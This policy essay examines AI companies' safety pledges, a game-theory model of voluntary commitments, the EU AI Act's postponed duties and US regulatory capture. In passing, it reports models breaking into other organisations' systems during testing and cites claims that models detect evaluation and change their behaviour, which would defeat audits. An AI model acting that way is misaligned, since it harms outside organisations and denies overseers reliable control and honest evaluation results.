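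There is some evidence that precautions spread from one developer to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and some developers introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Such practices cost a developer relatively little and may help it hire. A rival that ignores a long pause, however, gains customers, which may outweigh the loss of a few disappointed recruits. Anthropic's two arguments are consistent only if cheap precautions spread easily and expensive ones hardly spread at all. If expensive ones also spread, a pause by one company would be less futile than Anthropic feared when it rewrote its policy.

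Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic draws its rivals into both the race to superintelligence and the race on safety. He thinks this is a poor trade if Anthropic's own safety standards are still woefully inadequate, as he believes they are. Amodei allows that a company can influence others to some extent from behind, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic needs to lead at all. A smaller worry of his is that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, giving other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. Amodei would probably reply that a company which falls too far behind loses its influence.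 The disagreement then depends on how much Anthropic speeds up other companies, which nobody has measured well.

The closest thing to a test with an expensive precaution came in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest model, "Model 2", but that its staff were already using it heavily for coding and for producing data. That use could help Anthropic get ahead even without a public release.

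By the start of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed pauses in some of their training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had halted its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks after three incidents that it disclosed in July. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause. It is hard to tell how much either company was following the other, because both had just had a scare, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited an open letter from AI companies' employees. Fortune also quoted a commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything. Anthropic's delay in November met that request, since by Amodei's account it did not follow an incident.

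## Pledges that AI companies made to governments

Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and could amend it without anyone else's agreement. AI companies have also made joint promises at three government-hosted events: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026. A joint promise should be easier to keep, because a company loses less by holding back if its rivals hold back too. But it helps only if each company has some reason to think the others will keep their word.

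### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, making sixteen. The companies made eight promises. Before releasing a model, they would have staff and outsiders attack it to find flaws. They would share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. Several promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and all were to last until laws covered much the same issues.

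The Seoul pledge came closer to a promise to halt. Sixteen companies signed it at first, including Zhipu AI of China, Samsung of South Korea and Mistral of France. Each agreed that by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating the levels of risk it would not accept. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also requires each company to keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate and to give named people the resources to do so. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that signatories promised not to develop models whose risks they could not keep acceptable. This is an if-then commitment much like Anthropic's original one, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them.

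The third pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a single page of text followed by a page of signatures. President Donald Trump signed it with one senior executive from each of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the Accord covers the models these companies already sell.

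| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies at first | 6 companies and the president |
| Main promise | Test models, protect weights, publish reports | Publish a framework and stay below its risk thresholds | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None for most items | February 2025 for the framework | None reported |
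| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Mostly the company itself | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation |

### The Accord's four layers

Several signatories had just had embarrassing accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' systems.

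Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's server. The first of the four layers is the set of controls that should have prevented this. Companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether anyone has fixed the faults it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who separately assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with the problem. Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way.

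This could have helped at OpenAI, if the New York Times report is right. Executives would find it harder to dismiss a warning that also went to independent directors. The promise about hacking is also unusually concrete for a pledge of this kind, because whether a model broke into somebody's server is a yes-or-no question.

The rest of the pact is looser. According to the longest extracts from its text, in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company could therefore adopt a weak test for biological weapons knowledge, run it as planned and pass the audit. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a broader version of this criticism in *Trump's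 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Nothing in the four layers gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. The auditor reports to the board committee, which might insist on a delay, but its members are still directors of the company, even though they are supposed to be independent of management. The government's separate framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, is also voluntary. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish this framework, because the process was confidential and gave the government priority access to models. Outsiders could hardly tell what a company had agreed to under the framework, let alone whether it had complied.

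Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Even with better legal drafting, an auditor with full access could then honestly report that the controls work when they do not.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

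A promise can create a moral obligation even if no court will enforce it. On the ordinary view, someone who breaks a promise wrongs the people they made it to, and those people may fairly blame them. Blame is easier here because six well-known people signed a short public document. But a moral obligation restrains people only as far as they care about keeping it or about what others will think. Both motives have some force, but a rival can't easily rely on them when a model worth billions is ready to ship.

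It is also unclear whom the promise binds. The executives who signed may feel bound, but their successors may not, and directors also have duties to investors. On the government's side, the Biden administration received the 2023 pledges but left office in January 2025, and its successor had little reason to hold the companies to them.

Anthropic's November delays are poor evidence that the pledge is working. Anthropic announced them two months after the signing, but the Accord calls for controls and audits, which a company can have without delaying anything. The access Anthropic has given outside evaluators, however, is in the spirit of the Accord's third layer.

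### How well companies kept the earlier pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen at zero.

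These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it scores zero. Some signatories also trained no frontier models and may reasonably have thought that parts of the pledge did not apply to them. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that eleven companies had poor security, but much stronger evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they did, which is a problem for a pledge that others are supposed to rely on.

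The Seoul pledge committed companies to publishing a framework by a deadline. Twelve companies published one, although some were late or incomplete. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest and OpenAI second at 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so part of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. Almost no company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or named a capability at which it would pause development.

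The missing pause thresholds matter most here. The companies had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds, but most of them then left the stopping point vague. They therefore fell short of their own standard, whereas their low totals probably owe something to the 65 criteria from aviation and nuclear power, which are arguably harsh for a young field.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

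Even a numerical promise can be hard to check. On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the first White House pledge, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate to the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. OpenAI made this promise to the public rather than to a government, but it was more specific than anything in the joint pledges.

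In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The sources may have had grievances, but their account is consistent with Leike's public remarks.

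OpenAI might have defended itself by pointing to the wording. "Secured to date" fixes the amount in July 2023, and the announcement does not specify when the team should get it. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by then, and used 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The team would be owed 20 units out of 4,000, or half of one per cent of what OpenAI used, and could receive most of them in the final year without any breach. Many readers presumably understood the pledge as a promise to devote a fifth of the company's resources to safety. Because OpenAI did not publish how it allocated its computing power, the public learned of the shortfall only when people left or talked to reporters.

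### A model in which voluntary pledges work

In theory, voluntary promises can restrain a race if somebody punishes the companies that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing through *W* rounds of work towards a prize *B*. In each round, they also share a smaller market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe company bears a cost *c* per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves at a faster speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it gained.

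In one set of numbers from the paper, *W* is 100, *B* is 10,000, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. If the chance of disaster is 50%, a company's average payoff per round is as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* = 51 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) = 76.2 | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) = 38.5 |

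The two companies face a collective action problem. Each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but each would get a payoff of 51 if both were safe and only 38.5 if both were unsafe.

The dilemma arises only at some levels of risk. When the prize is much larger than the other sums, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But companies that copy whoever is doing well will settle on safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. The paper treats the range between those figures as the dilemma zone. The dilemma is milder in the upper part of this zone, where *p* is above 67%, because a company that trusted its rival to be safe would want to be safe too, and distrust is what keeps them both unsafe.

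Han and colleagues then let the companies sign an agreement to be safe, which takes effect only if both sign and costs each a small sum. This produces five strategies:

- sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner who breaks it
- sign and keep the agreement, but leave the punishing to others
- sign and cheat
- refuse to sign and take risks openly
- refuse to sign and be safe anyway.

The first two kinds of company act safely only with a partner that has signed. They also take risks with any partner that hasn't, so a company gains no advantage over them by not signing.

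Punishment slows the cheater and may also slow the honest company that imposes it. In the paper's example of efficient punishment, the cheater's speed falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the honest company's falls by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, so the honest company now wins the race. If punishing also slows the honest company by 1, it stops altogether while the cheater continues at 0.5. In general, the honest company stays ahead only if the cheater's loss of speed exceeds its own by more than *s* − 1, the cheater's speed advantage before punishment. If an outside institution does the punishing, the honest company loses no speed, so the institution only needs to slow the cheater by more than *s* − 1.

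The researchers simulated 100 companies that imitate successful competitors and occasionally try something else. Companies that openly took risks did best when the danger was low. Those that signed and punished did best in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those that were safe without signing did best when the danger was high. Companies that signed and then cheated survived where punishment was inefficient. Without the option to sign, punishing every unsafe company also suppressed risk-taking at low levels of danger, where the companies as a group gained from it. The voluntary scheme is attractive because nobody has to know the true danger in advance.

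That conclusion ignores harm to the public, because a disaster in the model only wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings. If a disaster also did everyone else harm worth nine times the prize, then, ignoring the smaller sums, risk-taking would be bad for society whenever *p* was above about 3.3%, instead of 33%. Developers who openly took risks would still go unpunished because they never signed, and they would be imposing most of the danger on people who had no say. The model therefore supports voluntary agreements much more as a cure for rivalry between developers than as protection for the public.

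### Whether the real pledges meet the condition

An agreement can work this way only if other parties notice a breach, someone can punish it, and the punishment takes away the cheater's lead. In the model, honest companies also stop holding back when a rival has not signed.

None of the three pledges has a punishment of this kind. The nearest thing is damage to reputation, which Han and colleagues suggest as one possible sanction. But if carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, bad publicity would have to slow it by more than a third to outweigh the gain. A low score in an academic paper is very unlikely to do that, though a mass departure of researchers might. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so an outright lie about keeping a pledge could conceivably lead to a case, but wording as loose as "robust internal controls" would make it hard to win.

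Breaches have become somewhat easier to notice. In 2023 nobody was responsible for checking for them. The Seoul pledge at least let outsiders see which companies had failed to publish a framework, and the Accord adds an auditor. But under the four layers, the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals and the public cannot act on the findings. Rost says accountability requires outsiders to be able to observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. The Accord provides for observation and justification mostly inside the company. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest design among the six kinds of AI oversight he compares, but he also says they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

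### The case for voluntary pledges, and the reply

Supporters of these pledges rarely claim that the pledges are enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the Accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei also called it a start. The Accord does have the advantage of speed. The companies signed it less than two months after Meta became the third of them to disclose a testing incident, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time.

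Pledges can also encourage lasting habits. AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the same month as the first White House pledge, which included a promise to share information about risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of its members later signed an agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Sharing a newly discovered weakness requires little sacrifice and helps everyone who signed, so companies can probably keep doing it without the threat of penalties. Their cooperation on this is weaker evidence of whether they would jointly agree to stop development.

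The best argument for a pledge may be that it can serve as a draft for a later law. Legislators can see which practices companies have managed to adopt, and companies that have promised to follow a rule find it awkward to call it impossible. The safety frameworks that followed Seoul became part of European and Californian rules. The Accord's signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the document a positive step in many ways, but he values it as a path to self-regulation rather than to law.

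A pledge can take the place of the law it was supposed to prepare for. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If voters and legislators believe that, the pressure for a law falls just as the industry grows richer and better able to resist one, which is the sequence Callander warned about. A pledge with a fixed date for legislation, or with audits the public could read, would be less likely to displace a law. Companies that intend to keep their pledge would lose little by agreeing to either.

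## The European Union's postponed AI rules

A law should be harder to abandon than a pledge, because changing it takes votes and usually some public argument. The European Union's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, with a fixed start date for each of its duties. Two years later, the EU postponed the duties on many high-risk systems six days before they were due to start. It kept several other dates and added a new ban. Comparing these decisions may help explain why some of the Act's commitments held and others didn't.

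### The original timetable

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A company that sells a high-risk system must, among other things, document how the system works, check the quality of its data and make sure people can oversee it.

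*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original dates for high-risk systems, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) covers the earlier stages. The new dates come from the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
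|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

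The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. Companies were supposed to find the details in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission requested these standards in 2023. Authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

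### From "no pause" to a postponement

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission to postpone the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* names Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML among the companies that asked for a delay.

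The next day, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that there would be no pause. He said that these were legal deadlines and that there was "very little we can do about it". A journalist replied that the Commission's executive vice-president had that week promised a decision on pausing the deadlines. The journalist added that this decision would depend on the standards, which nobody expected before the summer of 2026. Regnier answered that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that another official ruled out an "overall moratorium" in September.

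The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed postponing the high-risk duties until the Commission had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. The duties would then start six months later for Annex III and twelve months later for Annex I. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Commission also proposed giving generative AI systems already on the market six more months to start marking their output as AI-generated, but the final law cut this to four months. Neither change paused the whole Act, so the Commission could say it had never agreed to an overall moratorium.

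Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the condition and kept the final dates. Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, had asked for the same fixed dates, as Niestadt noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service. Under the Commission's version, the duties would have started earlier if the standards had arrived sooner, and no later than they do under the final law.

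Talks between Parliament and the Council stalled in late April 2026 after 12 hours. Bracy, in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, attributes this to a dispute over how the Act overlaps with industry-specific rules. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. If they had missed the August deadline, the original duties would have applied without the standards.

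Support for the delay came mostly from business. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards. Smaller companies that answered the Commission's consultation asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Campaign groups and citizens disputed that the timeline needed revising. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", as Armangau reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

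### Why a distant start date invites delay

In 2024, a company selling software that sorts job applications had little reason to oppose a requirement that was two years away. It may not have known whether the Act covered its product or what compliance would cost. By early 2026, the cost was in its budget because it had to hire staff, write documentation and perhaps withdraw a product.

The people the duties protect had learned nothing comparable. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, gave the example of someone who is denied a loan because of a biased model and never knows why. Someone who will be rejected by such a model in 2027 could hardly have objected in 2026.

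The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, Niestadt reports. Spread over roughly 450 million people in the EU, that is between 15 and 45 cents each. If the duties would have spared the average person more harm than that during the delay, the postponement did more harm than good, leaving aside any effect on innovation. The Commission's proposal gave no figure for that harm, reasoning that the changes did not affect which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. That is true, but it leaves out any harm that occurs before the duties apply.

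Expecting a delay can also help cause one. Suppose preparing for the duties costs a company €1 million, which is wasted if the EU postpones them and the requirements change. Being unprepared when the duties start costs €3 million. The company should prepare only if the chance of a postponement is below two thirds. If most companies think the chance is higher, few will be ready, and industry will truthfully tell legislators that it cannot comply in time. By postponing the duties once, the EU has probably made companies less willing to prepare for December 2027.

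Because of the delay, some systems will never have to comply. A grace period already in the Act exempts any high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start, unless its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers later units of the same model. A company that first sells a loan-scoring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without complying, although under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so many exemptions may not last long, but companies now have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes.

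### Were late standards the real reason?

A simpler explanation is that the rules were not ready. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and both problems were real. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the full set of standards was still unpublished after its deadline. Many governments had also missed the deadline for naming authorities, and until they named them, the independent bodies that certify some systems could not get official status. The TIC Council, which represents those bodies, complained about this in Armangau's report. Its members stood to earn money from the duties, so at least one concentrated interest favored the original timetable.

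Late standards explain only part of the package. The largest saving, €222.75 million, was to come from relieving companies of a duty to make sure their staff understood AI, and that duty did not depend on the standards. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes Europe's turn from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. It also cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) relays criticism that the changes put companies' interests ahead of human rights.

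The reason for the delay is also weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that for these systems the delay "helps in form but not in substance". The agents' makers face risks that the standards won't cover, so they will have to work out their own precautions whenever the duties begin.

The EU could also have taken the milder step of delaying only the penalties for high-risk systems, as it had already done for general-purpose models. The duties on those models began in August 2025, but the EU held back its power to fine their providers for a year. Under the same approach, companies with high-risk systems would have had to make a reasonable attempt to comply in 2026 and faced penalties only once the standards existed. This would not have worked for every product, because some certificates would still have been impossible to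 obtain. But it would have covered many of the uses in Annex III, where companies can often assess their own systems.

Civil society groups and data protection authorities also had some influence. They objected to the Commission's proposal that companies no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, and the final law kept a simplified form of registration. Late standards probably made some delay likely regardless of lobbying. Industry pressure better explains why the EU chose a blanket delay and loosened other duties as well.

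### When a postponement counts as learning

The best-known argument for keeping rules flexible comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can change its course fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

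The dilemma partly supports both waiting and acting early. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct later. By that standard, postponing the high-risk duties does little damage if companies can still change or withdraw their systems cheaply in 2028, but much more if banks and hospitals have organised their work around those systems by then. The grace period makes correction harder because it exempts the systems that have been in use the longest.

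Legislators can commit to a law and still allow for learning by tying its start to a condition instead of a date. Suppose a set of duties would bring the public benefits worth €100 million, and complying would cost €60 million if the standards were ready but €140 million if they were not. A law with a fixed start date yields a net gain of €40 million if the standards are ready and a net loss of €40 million if they are not. If legislators decide on the day and always give in to pressure for delay, nothing is gained or lost. The fixed date is therefore better than deciding on the day only if the standards are more likely than not to be ready. A law that starts when the standards are ready does at least as well as either, because it gains €40 million if they are ready on time and loses nothing if they are not.

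Such a condition could tempt companies to delay the standards, which they often help to write. A final cut-off date limits what they can gain by delaying. The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a similar problem in "Commitment vs. Flexibility" (2006), about a person who is tempted to overspend but may also have good reasons to spend. They found that, under certain conditions, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave the person free to save more. The Commission's proposal was similar in that it set a latest start date and allowed an earlier one.

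One way to judge a postponement is to ask whether the people who made the promise would have allowed the exception if they had foreseen the facts. This is easiest to answer when they wrote the exception down in advance. The 2024 Act set fixed dates for its high-risk rules and no conditions for delaying them, so one has to guess. Lawmakers might well have chosen a later date had they known the standards would be late, and to that extent the delay looks like an adjustment to new information.

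The delay looks worse because the governments that helped cause it, by being slow to appoint authorities, also sat in the Council that approved it. A government that can postpone a duty because it has not prepared for it has less reason to prepare. The Commission also published no separate impact assessment, calling the changes technical and saying there were no options it could meaningfully compare. Yet Parliament and the Council soon replaced its conditional dates with fixed ones, so there was surely at least one alternative to compare.

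Under the amending law, the Commission should have standards and guidance in place in good time, but the new dates, like the old ones, will not move if it doesn't. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, it will be much harder to believe that a lack of standards was the main reason for delay. If the standards are late again, it would be reasonable to ask why nobody had planned for that.

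### What the EU kept and what it added

While postponing the high-risk duties, the EU banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but it became law eight months later and took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images.

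Visible victims, many of whom could speak for themselves, seem to have helped win support for the ban on AI sexual abuse images. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) traces the ban to public anger over sexualised deepfakes on social media, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. This fits Chatham House's argument that binding rules usually follow disasters, as international nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl and stricter bank capital rules followed the 2008 crisis.

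The ban also placed little burden on most companies, which had no wish to sell such systems, so the existence of victims may not fully explain why it passed. But legislators imposed a duty to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions at about four months' notice, with no harmonised standard to define them. That weakens the claim that companies cannot comply with a general duty until standards exist, although the high-risk rules are far more complicated.

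Readiness is a better explanation than recent incidents for why the EU kept its timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission enforces these rules itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities, and it had a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow. Recent incidents cannot explain the decision because Parliament voted on the Omnibus in June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Chief executives had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models and did not get one, which counts against the idea that the EU simply gave way to whoever lobbied hardest.

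The incidents may well explain how the Commission is using its powers. It sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Any investigation would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought they might still count as a failure to assess risk. If the Act does not cover them, the EU's powers over general-purpose models may not extend to some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, which can come before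 anyone outside the company uses it.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. If halting a project would cost a company $2 billion, the maximum fine would exceed that loss only if the company's sales were above about $67 billion a year, even if the company were certain to be fined. A fine of that size could easily deter a company from skipping a risk assessment, but it would be much less likely to make one give up a model.

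The Omnibus added a potentially stronger commitment device for AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission's AI Office can make them legally binding. If the company breaks one, it faces a fine, plus up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it fails to comply. A company taking in $100 million a day could owe up to $5 million a day, and it would still be bound by the commitment if it rewrote its own safety policy.

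## The fight over AI law in the United States

Congress has never passed a general law on frontier AI, so it has had no rules like Europe's to postpone. Instead, states, presidents and companies have fought over who may write such rules and how strict they may be. Both sides have spent money and voters have had a chance to respond, so the American case is a fair test of the claim that concentrated interests defeat diffuse ones.

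### What capture theory predicts

The economist George Stigler gave that claim its best-known form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit. A government can help an industry by subsidising it, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes or fixing prices. An industry with a lot at stake can offer politicians the votes and campaign money they want, while most voters lose too little to follow the issue. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and tighter where railways faced more competition from trucks.

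Sam Peltzman, in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), argued that politicians rarely give an industry everything it wants, because even inattentive voters react if they lose enough. His model concerned prices, but it can be adapted to safety rules. Let *B*(*s*) be the public benefit of a rule of strictness *s*, and *C*(*s*) its cost to the industry. Suppose a politician gains one unit of support for each dollar of public benefit and loses *w* units for each dollar of cost, where *w* is large because the industry is organised. The politician's support, *B*(*s*) − *wC*(*s*), is then highest where

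*B*′(*s*) = *w* · *C*′(*s*).

If *w* is 10, the politician adopts only requirements that bring the public at least $10 for every dollar they cost the industry. A duty to publish a safety plan might cost developers $2 million and benefit the public by $50 million, so it passes. A duty to hold back dangerous models might cost $2 billion and benefit the public by $10 billion, so it fails even though the public would gain five times what the companies lost.

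Peltzman's version implies that cheap safety rules should pass and expensive ones should fail, unless the public becomes angry enough to lower *w*. Stigler's version also implies that the biggest developers should favour rules that shut out smaller rivals.

### What California and New York gave up

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued over violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The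 actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require anyone to withhold a model. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

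SB 53 kept a size threshold and dropped the expensive duties, as Peltzman's version predicts. If the size threshold had been Newsom's main concern, the second law would probably have covered small but dangerous models. A more charitable explanation is that SB 53 followed the advice of an expert group Newsom convened after the veto, which had recommended starting with transparency while the evidence on risk was still thin. Both explanations may be true.

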